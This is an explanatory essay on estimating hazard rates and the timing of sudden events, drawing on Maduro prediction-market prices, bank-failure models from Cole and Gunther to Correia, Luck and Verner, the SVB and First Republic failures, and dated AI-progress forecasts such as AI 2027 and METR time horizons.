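### A hazard rate from market prices

A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of roughly 7%. If contracts on the same event have successive deadlines, their prices imply a hazard rate for each period between deadlines.

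Traders were betting on such a set of contracts about Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, when American forces seized him on January 3, 2026. Accrue's *Maduro out by...?* lists how far each Polymarket price jumped when the contracts paid out, so the earlier prices can be calculated. The table counts days from January 2.

| Deadline in 2026 | Price | Chance of removal since the previous deadline, if still in power | Hazard rate per year |
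|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 7.2 cents | 7% | 0.9 |
| February 28 | 10.5 cents | 4% | 0.5 |
| March 31 | 18.5 cents | 9% | 1.1 |
| December 31 | 41.5 cents | 28% | 0.4 |

The first two prices differ by 3.3 cents, which implies a 3.3% chance that Maduro would lose power in February. He had a 92.8% chance of still being president at the end of January, so if he was, his chance of losing power in February was 3.3/92.8, or about 4%. Over 28 days, this is a hazard rate of about 0.5 a year.

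There is no obvious reason why February should have been safer than January or March. The dip probably reflects thin trading, since the February contract had a volume of only $812,000, compared with $11 million for January. If its price had been 13 cents, the hazard rate would have been between 0.8 and 0.9 in all three months. Small errors in neighboring prices therefore change the hazard rate a lot, so reading these contracts as one curve is more reliable than reading them month by month. Trading does keep later contracts from being cheaper than earlier ones. If March were cheaper than February, anyone could buy March, bet against February and be sure of a profit.

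These prices gave Maduro a 58.5% chance of still being in power at the end of 2026, and he lost power the next day. This does not prove that the prices were wrong, because an event with a 7% chance of happening in January should sometimes happen in January. Traders had also exchanged $34.6 million on whether he would lose power in 2025, and those who bet "yes" lost their entire stakes three days before he was captured.

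Prices differed across markets. Kalshi's price implied a chance of around 13% that Maduro would leave office before February, according to Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened* (2026). On Polymarket, a competing market, prices for his removal began to climb shortly before 10 p.m. on the night of the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that an account less than a week old had bet more than $30,000 on his removal by January 31 and made a profit of more than $400,000, which raised suspicions of insider trading. Most traders could only estimate a hazard rate, but anyone who knew about the operation had a date, just as a firm's managers know the level at which they will default.

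### Money tied up until the deadline

Long-dated contracts can also be mispriced even when every trader knows the true probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some impossible event happens within five years, and it trades at 15 cents. Someone who bets against it pays 85 cents now and is certain to get $1 in five years. The same 85 cents would grow to $1.03 in a bank account with 4% interest, so nobody has a reason to correct the price. The bet is better than the bank only when the price is above 17.8 cents (1 − 1/1.04^5).

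| Time to deadline | Highest price for an impossible event at which the bank is still as good |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 2 years | 7.5 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents |

These are upper limits, and prices may be lower. But if contracts on an event that could never happen all traded at their limits across different deadlines, their prices would imply a constant hazard rate of 0.039 a year, entirely because of the interest rate.

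The same applies to likelier events. If the true chance is 20%, buying a five-year contract earns more on average than a bank deposit only if the price is below 16 cents, and betting against it earns more only if the price is above 34 cents. Between those prices, a trader who knows the true chance has no reason to trade. A trader who has paid for the contract with their own money can hold it until the deadline, unlike a hedge fund whose investors may withdraw, but still loses the interest.

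Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains why tying up traders' money until a market resolves tends to push prices towards 50%. At a price of 20 cents, buyers tie up 20 cents and those who bet against them tie up 80, so waiting costs the buyers less. At 80 cents the reverse is true. An earlier study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, covering 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, found this pattern. Prices were fairly accurate near the deadline, but further from it they were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

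The two largest prediction markets now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi started in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to Maresca, at rates similar to savings accounts. This removes most of the problem for someone who would otherwise leave the money in a bank. But a trader who expects 8% a year from shares and gets 4% on the contract still has little reason to bet against an impossible event priced below about 17 cents. The interest also depends on the position's current value, so it halves if the price halves.

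When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract longer than about a year and a half had run to completion since these interest payments began, so he simulated a market with AI language models as the traders. Lengthening the contract from four days to two years made prices only 0.72 percentage points less accurate, compared with Page and Clemen's estimates of 4.7 to 10.9. Paying interest removed about 83% of that loss and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The effect on participation is probably the more reliable result. Other researchers have found AI traders to be more rational than people in such experiments, so the simulation may understate how wrong real prices become.

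Tied-up money cannot explain every price that is too close to 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le compared prices with outcomes by fitting the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If a is zero and b is one, a price of 70 cents means a 70% chance. If b is above one, prices are too close to 50 cents. The table gives Le's estimates of b for Kalshi.

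| Time before the contract closed | Politics | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 1 to 2 days | 1.52 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| A week to a month | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 1.20 | 1.74 |

Sports prices fit the theory of tied-up money fairly well, since they are too close to 50% more than a month before the end and accurate near it. Political prices are too close to 50% even in the last two days, when the lost interest is a tiny fraction of a cent. Similarly, a contract on the Iranian government falling by June 30, 2026 traded at 1.4 cents on June 12, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?*. Interest at 4% for those 18 days would justify only about 0.2 cents.

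The pattern near the deadline may differ between markets. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that sports prices are accurate midway through a contract but much less accurate just before it ends. Le's figures for sports barely show this change.

The correction suggested by Le's estimates could easily mislead someone forecasting a collapse. With b at 1.83 and a at zero, Maduro's January price of 7.2 cents would become a probability of about 1%, and he was gone by January 3. One event is not enough to reject the correction, but many of Le's political contracts are on elections, which have a known date, so the same b may not apply to the sudden removal of a president.

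### AI forecasters and successive deadlines

Software can ask an AI model about many deadlines at almost no cost, so the mistake in the Assad experiment is easy to check for. Some developers already warn their models about it. The forecasting instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tell the model to consider other periods, and suggest that a 40% chance in 12 months might correspond to 10% in three. This advice is sensible, since a constant hazard rate would give 12% in three months, but the instructions alone don't show that the model follows it.

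*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured whether a model's probabilities contradict one another. (A Dutch book is a set of bets on which someone with contradictory probabilities is certain to lose money.) The model received 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chances of various movements on a single day years later. The average inconsistency was 0.0080 at 2 years, 0.0070 at 5 years and 0.0077 at 10 years, so it did not grow for more distant dates. But the model had to assume that the stock would still be trading, which left out the possibility that the company would fail.

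In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web searches, on 1,587 questions from mid-2026. For each question they generated related ones, including its opposite and a series in which each event implied the next. For example, an institution that falls by March has also fallen by June, so the probability for June must be at least as high. The probabilities of a question and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.1's typically missed by about 22 percentage points. In the series, the model broke the required order by an average of 1.9 points per step, counting the steps it got right as zero.

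Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading all the related forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasons for them. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, by 9.3%. Making the smallest changes that would satisfy the rules removed every inconsistency but reduced the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without GPT-5.1's reasons, the trained model reduced it by only 2.7%. Most of the extra accuracy therefore seems to have come from comparing the reasons, so forecasters should expect little improvement in accuracy from only making their probabilities for successive deadlines consistent.

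The rule for a series of events is also easy to satisfy, because it only requires a later deadline to have a probability at least as high as an earlier one. The size of the increase doesn't have to be reasonable. A model that gave Assad's government a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six would pass.

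## Bank failures and crisis warnings in the data, 1995 to 2026

Forecasters who gave Assad's government almost the same chance of falling within three months as within six had failed to distinguish how weak it was from how soon it might fall. The two are easier to distinguish for banks, because thousands of them publish similar accounts and regulators record the day each one closes. In *Separating the Likelihood and Timing of Bank Failure* (1995), Federal Reserve economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther used the wave of American bank failures between 1986 and 1992 to study them separately.

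A standard survival model assumes that every bank will fail if one waits long enough. Cole and Gunther's model instead gives each bank a probability, p, of belonging to a group that will fail, and a separate survival function, S(t), that applies only to that group. The chance that a bank is still open after t years is then

(1 − p) + pS(t).

The forecaster in the first section, who was 70% sure that an institution would eventually fail, used this formula with p = 0.7 and a constant hazard rate of 0.2. In Cole and Gunther's version, p and S(t) both depend on the bank's accounts, and an item in those accounts can affect one without affecting the other.

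The separation matters because which of two banks is riskier may depend on the deadline. Suppose the first bank has a 60% chance of being doomed, with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year if it is. The second has a 20% chance of being doomed, with a hazard rate of 1 a year if it is. The second bank is more likely to fail within one year (13% against 6%), but the first is more likely to fail within ten years (38% against 20%).

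Cole and Gunther found that capital, troubled loans and net income helped to explain how soon a failing bank would close, but many of the other items that analysts usually include did not. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) report in their research review, *Bank Failures*, that low liquidity and risky lending do help to identify which banks will fail.

Halling and Hayden, in *Bank failure prediction*, tried a related method on 1,100 Austrian banks between 1995 and 2002. They first used the central bank's existing model to flag banks at risk, for example when the estimated chance of failure stayed above 1.6% for two quarters running. They then fitted a second model to the flagged banks alone, which also took account of how long each had been at risk. The two steps together were more accurate than a single model, but the time a bank had already spent at risk contributed little. Most of the gain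 came from letting different variables matter for flagged banks, such as management quality and size relative to neighboring banks. (No Austrian bank actually defaulted in those years, so "failure" here meant trouble serious enough to need a merger or outside help, which about 150 banks experienced.)

### Warnings for whole countries

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries called for an international early warning system for financial crises. Economists had been trying to build one for years. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe showed in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices tended to precede banking crises, but most such signals were weak. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that a fairly large rise in credit (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by only 2.8 percentage points.

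In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) investigated whether anyone could have known which countries would suffer most. They measured the damage in 107 countries by combining changes in national income, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. They tested more than sixty possible causes, all dated 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, house prices, credit growth and foreign reserves. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices reliably predicted how badly a country fared. Their update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), used other measures and other groups of countries and again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed to suffer less.

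The 2009 test should have been easier than real forecasting, since Rose and Spiegel already knew that a crisis had happened and in which year. They concluded that a system that also had to predict the date would do worse. But they studied only one crisis, which may have been a shock that spread from the United States to other countries regardless of their condition. Their result is strong evidence against ranking countries before a shock of that kind, but weaker evidence against doing so before crises that grow out of a country's own lending.

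*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) had more success with about 50 crises in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They looked for credit booms and price booms that happened together. A country is in their "red zone" if its credit growth over the past three years is in the top fifth of their sample and its asset price growth is in the top third. They calculated this separately for businesses, using share prices, and for households, using house prices.

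| Situation | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years | Three-year figure if the hazard rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 45% | 34% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Neither credit nor prices growing fast | | 7% | |

The last column is calculated from the first. For households, the two three-year figures nearly match, so the warning raises the hazard rate to about 0.15 a year but gives no further information about when the crisis will come. After a business boom, the risk rises after the first year. A country that avoids a crisis in that year has a 37% chance of one in the following two, or about 20% a year.

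The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there through 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A forecast of a crisis within three years would have been wrong if made in 2002 or 2003 and right if made in 2004, 2005 or 2006. Greenwood and colleagues also estimated three-year risk with an adjustment for how many other countries were in the red zone. Their adjusted estimate for the United States rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. For Germany, which had no boom of its own, they estimated a 37% risk in 2007, and a crisis began there in 2008.

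These probabilities are useful, but most red-zone warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years, and 36% of crises had neither warning in the three years before. The date of a national crisis also depends partly on how a crisis is defined. One standard list dates the start of Britain's most recent crisis to 2007 and another to 2008, while a third list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the other two omit. The choice of list can therefore determine whether a forecast with a one-year window counts as correct.

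### Thirty-seven thousand banks

Individual banks fail far more often than countries have crises, so there is much better evidence about bank failures. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) assembled the accounts of 37,361 American banks, of which 5,120 failed. Their data cover all federally chartered banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. For the years before 1935, they count a bank as failed if the government appointed a receiver to wind it up, which leaves out banks that stopped paying depositors and then reopened.

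Failing banks usually followed a similar path. Their assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before failure, mainly through lending, and then shrank. In the modern data, the share of loans in default rose by 10 percentage points over the last five years before failure, and capital fell by 8% of assets. The banks also came to rely on fixed-term deposits and borrowing from other lenders, which Correia and colleagues call noncore funding. This funding is expensive, and its providers watch the bank's health more closely than ordinary depositors do.

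To turn this pattern into forecasts, they estimated an equation of the form

chance of failure = α + β₁I + β₂N + β₃(I × N) + β₄G + β₅E,

where I measures solvency through profits, N is noncore funding as a share of assets, G is the bank's growth over three years and E stands for national economic growth and inflation. The product I × N allows heavy borrowing to be more dangerous for a bank that is losing money. A bank among the worst 5% on both solvency and funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, in the historical and the modern data alike. The average was 2.5% before 1935 and 1% after 1959.

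A bank's growth gives a rough clue to when it might fail. In the modern data, the banks whose balance sheets had shrunk or grown least were the most likely to fail within a year, while rapid growth was a poor predictor over that period. Over five years, the fastest-growing fifth of banks were the most likely to fail, so a lending boom is a medium-term warning.

Even so, 73% of the banks in the riskiest group survived for three years, which implies a hazard rate of only about 0.1 a year if the rate was constant. The risk also varied by period. *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, used an earlier version of the data and put the weakest banks' three-year risk of failure at 14% between 1865 and 1904 and 42% in the Great Depression. A forecaster who applied the first period's rate to the second would have underestimated the risk by a factor of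 three.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Correia and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of failing banks a model catches against the share of surviving banks it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bank that failed a higher risk than a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing scores 50%, and models of national crises typically score between 65% and 75%.

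| AUC for failure within | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 85.1% | 94.5% |
| Three years | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| Five years | 77.5% | 80.5% |

The forecasts for each year use only data available by then, so they are a fair test of what someone could have predicted at the time, although the researchers chose the variables afterwards. The AUC scores are very high, but AUC measures how well the model ranks banks by risk, and the top-ranked bank may still be unlikely to fail soon.

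Suppose 1% of banks fail each year, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the banks that survive. Out of 10,000 banks, 100 fail and the test flags 90 of those. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 survivors. A flagged bank therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of failing that year, or about 8%, and the test raises 11 false alarms for every failure it catches.

Actual failures since 1959 have been even rarer, at about 34 a year for every 10,000 banks in the study's sample. The next table applies the model's published error rates to that number. The threshold is the estimated one-year risk at which the forecaster raises an alarm.

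| Threshold | Failing banks caught, of 34 | False alarms | Chance that a flagged bank fails within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 31 | 827 | 4% |
| 5% | 25 | 149 | 14% |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 30% |

With a stricter threshold for flagging banks, a larger share of alarms are correct, but the model misses more failures. When the threshold is strict enough that the model catches only one failing bank in ten, about 45% of flagged banks fail within a year. Some of the false alarms are only early, since a bank that survives the first year may fail in the next two.

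The model also predicts waves of failures. Correia and colleagues averaged the forecasts for all banks and compared the result with the share that failed the following year. The averages explained 40% of the variation in the failure rate over the whole period and 81% since 1970. They underpredicted failures in the worst years of the Depression.

Part of the recent improvement is probably because supervisors now usually decide when a failing bank shuts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has insured deposits since 1934, so most customers have little reason to run. Supervisors tend to close banks late, and after the 2008 financial crisis the failure rate was highest in 2010. A 1991 law requires a bank that is critically short of capital to raise more within 90 days or close, which gives outsiders a deadline, but only when the bank is already close to failing.

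### Why depositors waited

The accuracy of these forecasts is harder to explain for the years before deposit insurance. Alert depositors should withdraw their money as soon as public accounts show that a bank will probably fail, just as holders of a doomed currency should sell it early. The bank should then fail soon after the first bad figures appear, leaving no long period in which it is open but its failure is predictable.

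Such periods were common. In the year before they failed, almost half of the failing banks before 1935 already had an estimated three-year risk above 20%, and about a third had one above 40%, in the study's more detailed models. Depositors had a lot to lose, since they lost 34% of their money on average when a bank failed. If a depositor has a probability p of losing a share L of the deposit within a year, the interest rate needed just to break even is

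pL / (1 − p).

With p at 20% and L at 34%, this is 8.5%. Correia and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a half of failing banks should have had to pay at least 5 percentage points more than the rate on safe government debt. They had no data on what these banks actually paid, but almost none of the federally chartered banks in a 1929 sample paid that much. They attribute this to many depositors being inattentive, or "sleepy", as they write in their review.

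False alarms do not excuse depositors for staying with flagged banks. An 8% chance of losing 34% of a deposit is an expected loss of nearly 3%, and for most people moving to a sounder bank would have cost much less. The same forecast can still be too unreliable for a regulator, because closing every flagged bank would shut 11 that would have survived the year for each one that was about to fail. A better excuse is that few depositors could have compared their bank's accounts with those of thousands of others, as the researchers did with computers a century later.

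Depositors' inattention helps explain why weak banks can be easy to identify while the date of failure stays uncertain. An insolvent bank can stay open as long as enough depositors leave their money in it, and its financial statements do not show when those depositors will start paying attention.

### Did the runs cause the failures?

Diamond and Dybvig's model of runs on sound banks implies that some failures should be unpredictable. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that panics had closed many solvent banks in the Depression. Friedman's favorite example was the Bank of United States in New York, which failed in December 1930 and which he called a "perfectly good bank."

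Considerable evidence supports the panic theory. Between 1880 and 1934, 58% of failing banks lost more than 7.5% of their deposits between their last published accounts and their closure, and a quarter lost more than 20%. The excess failures of the early 1930s also suggest that the banks' own weakness was not the only cause. A natural experiment provides further support. In 1930 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent more freely to troubled banks than the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did, and Gary Richardson and William Troost found that significantly fewer banks suspended business in Atlanta's district. If all the troubled banks had been hopelessly insolvent, emergency loans should have done little to save them.

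Correia and colleagues reply first that failures with runs were about as predictable as failures without them, and that banks in both groups looked equally weak beforehand. This rules out runs that hit banks at random as a common cause of failure, but runs could still have brought down weak banks that might otherwise have recovered, as the models with a single tipping point predict.

Their main evidence on that question is how much the receivers collected. On average, a failed bank's assets brought in 52% of their stated value. Some of that loss may have come from the failure itself, because a receiver may be worse than the bank's managers at collecting loans. Let R be the amount collected for every 100 of assets, D the bank's debts, ρ the share of value lost in the receivership, and v the extra value of the bank as a going concern. The bank was insolvent even without the run if

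R(1 + v) / (1 − ρ) < D.

If v is 5%, a bank that owed 75 and whose assets brought in 52 was solvent before the run only if the receivership destroyed at least 27% of its assets' value. That seems like a large loss, since receivers could wait years to sell and needed a court's approval.

The next table shows what share of all failures before deposit insurance could have come from runs on solvent banks, under different assumptions about ρ and v.

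| Value lost in receivership (ρ) | Extra value as a going concern (v) | Failures that a run on a solvent bank could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% |

Government examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. Later historians found that the Bank of United States had grown recklessly, lent heavily on property and hidden its losses through fraud, and that examiners knew of its problems well before December 1930.

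The recovery rates are strong evidence that most failed banks were insolvent, but the evidence is weaker for the Depression. If panics elsewhere had already pushed down property prices and incomes, the assets of a bank that was sound a year earlier would bring in little, and the calculation would count the bank as insolvent. The examiners' verdicts are also missing for 1932 and 1933. Because the study covers only banks that failed, it cannot measure the harm from runs after which the bank reopened. In related research, Correia, Luck and Verner found newspaper reports of more than 4,000 runs between 1863 and 1934. Some of these were on strong banks, which rarely failed because they could borrow from other banks, raise capital or stop paying out until the panic passed.

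For forecasting, the two sides are closer than they seem. Correia and colleagues accept that runs often determined when an insolvent bank closed.

### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) withdrew their money very quickly in March 2023. The bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had roughly tripled in size in three years. It had put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its profits and capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature, but it must disclose them. SVB's report for September 2022 showed $15.9 billion of these losses, about as much as its entire capital.

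Several people noticed SVB's losses before it failed. The investor William Martin described them in a series of Twitter posts on January 18, 2023. SVB's shares rose over the next two weeks, so anyone who had sold them short that day was losing money at the start of February. On February 23, Byrne Hobart wrote in a newsletter, The Diff, that the bank had recently been insolvent if its bonds were valued at market prices. Neither Martin nor Hobart said when it would fail. Federal Reserve supervisors had also issued many warnings, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

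The model in *Failing Banks* would not have singled SVB out. The bank's profit in 2022 was about 0.8% of its assets, and its fixed-term deposits and borrowing were roughly an eighth of its assets, compared with more than a third at an average bank. These figures give a one-year risk of failure slightly below average, using the published coefficients for modern banks and leaving out the bank's age. The model's record comes mostly from banks that made bad loans, which reduce profits for years before a failure. SVB's losses came from interest rates and appeared elsewhere in its accounts.

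A forecaster who looked at the bond losses alone would have had the opposite problem. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognized losses than SVB, relative to their assets. That is nearly 500 banks, and only five American banks failed in 2023. SVB was much more unusual in its depositors. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit or otherwise uninsured, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on such money. The two facts together would have put SVB near the top of a short list. (The government's later rescue measures probably saved some of the others, so five failures may understate how many banks were really in danger.)

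The run on SVB began with its announcement, after the stock market closed on Wednesday, March 8, that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Its customers were concentrated in one industry, and many took advice from the same investment firms. On Thursday they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and they asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning, less than two days after the announcement. Anyone who had the list of vulnerable banks in February could have named SVB, but forecasting the week of its failure would have required knowing when it planned to sell bonds and how its customers would react.

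Correia and colleagues cite research that identified runs on 22 banks that month, most of which survived. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12. First Republic, a San Francisco bank with wealthy customers, had a similar weakness. About two thirds of its deposits were uninsured. At the end of 2022, its low fixed-rate home loans were worth about $19 billion less than their stated value, a loss larger than its capital. Yet it stayed open until May 1, more than seven weeks after SVB closed.

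First Republic lasted longer mainly because others lent it the money to pay its depositors. It borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and from a Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender to banks, and on March 16 eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it. As with Greece, outside lenders could postpone the failure without making the borrower solvent. The government had also promised, before the run on First Republic reached its height, to protect every depositor at SVB and Signature, which made customers elsewhere less afraid.

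The loans also made the bank unprofitable. If First Republic had been paying 1% on $100 billion of deposits and had to replace them with loans at nearly 5%, its costs would rise by about $4 billion a year, more than twice its profit in 2022. A new Federal Reserve program would lend against government-backed bonds at face value, but First Republic mostly held home loans, which did not qualify.

On April 24, a date it had announced in advance, the bank published first-quarter results showing that customers had withdrawn about $100 billion. Its shares fell by almost half the next day, and within a week regulators had seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. Many investors then expected PacWest, a Los Angeles bank, to be next, and its shares fell by half in one day. PacWest never failed, and later that year it merged with a smaller rival.

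## Dating abrupt changes in AI, 2022 to 2026

Bank examiners can learn from thousands of past bank failures, but people trying to predict when AI will cause a sudden change have no past cases of quite the same kind. They rely instead on trends and the record of earlier technology forecasts. Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that those forecasts were often right about what would happen but wrong about when.

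Branwen's main example is a 1988 book about the Media Lab, a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's staff foresaw much of what became ordinary life in the next three decades, including smartphones, but few of them got rich from it because they acted a few years too early or too late. Investors in Pets.com were right that Americans would buy pet food online, but lost their money. Enthusiasts foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before screens and processors were good enough. One observer of the phone industry expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did.

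Branwen's explanation is that a new technology depends on several other things being ready, so a delay in any of them delays the technology. Good ideas also attract many companies that start at different times, so one of them usually starts at the right moment and gets the credit. But Branwen's examples are mostly technologies that did arrive, so they can't show how often confident forecasters were wrong about what would happen as well as when. Some AI forecasters have given dates with probabilities, which few of the visionaries did, so their record is a better test.

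### Too slow on mathematics, too fast on software

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they expected.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 27 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a median of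 27 years implies an 8% chance of success within about three years, so this miss alone could be bad luck. Together with the forecasts of 2021, it looks more like forecasters tend to underestimate AI at mathematics.

Early forecasts about software, by contrast, expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen a reasonable case that AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. At that success rate, the best model then could handle tasks of only a little over two hours. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expect high benchmark scores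 soon may not expect human-level AI soon, because some doubt that the scores mean much.

By late 2026, forecasting errors were mostly underestimates of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who had done well in their forecasts about Assad, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but also expected progress to be too slow, and only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months would have arrived in six to 18 months.

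A forecaster can also be too quick to admit an error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. A model released soon afterwards managed about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. In November METR's highest figure was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, but her January median now looks good.

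### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and far surpasses human experts by the end of that year. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely for the main events, but then had to add details they thought unlikely. For example, they gave the particular goals of their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

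The most likely date can be much earlier than the median date, as it is under a constant hazard rate. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, but his median was 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. The project also admits that it hadn't displayed the old medians prominently.

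In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI programming scores and company valuations were behind schedule, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

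The next table tracks their median forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
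|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median moved two years closer in about eight months. Part of the change in April came from faster progress, and part came from his judgment of what an automated coder must be able to do. He had assumed it must handle tasks that take a person three years, but a new model impressed him enough to cut this to one year. He estimates that task lengths double every four months, so this cut alone brings the date about six months closer.

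In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of their original scenario. In August they had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

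Such a large surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues' own methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their published ranges have been more dependable than their medians so far. Kokotajlo's 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which includes the estimates he gave in both January and August. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

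### A smooth trend and an unknown threshold

METR's measure is the task time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose some abrupt effect, such as replacing a whole department, begins when the horizon reaches a length H*. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, the number of months until then is

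t = d × log₂(H*/H₀).

If the effect requires a horizon of one work-month, or 160 hours, the horizon must grow almost sixfold. That takes about 2.6 doublings, or nine months. The table gives results for longer tasks and for the seven-month doubling time that METR reported earlier.

| Task length needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
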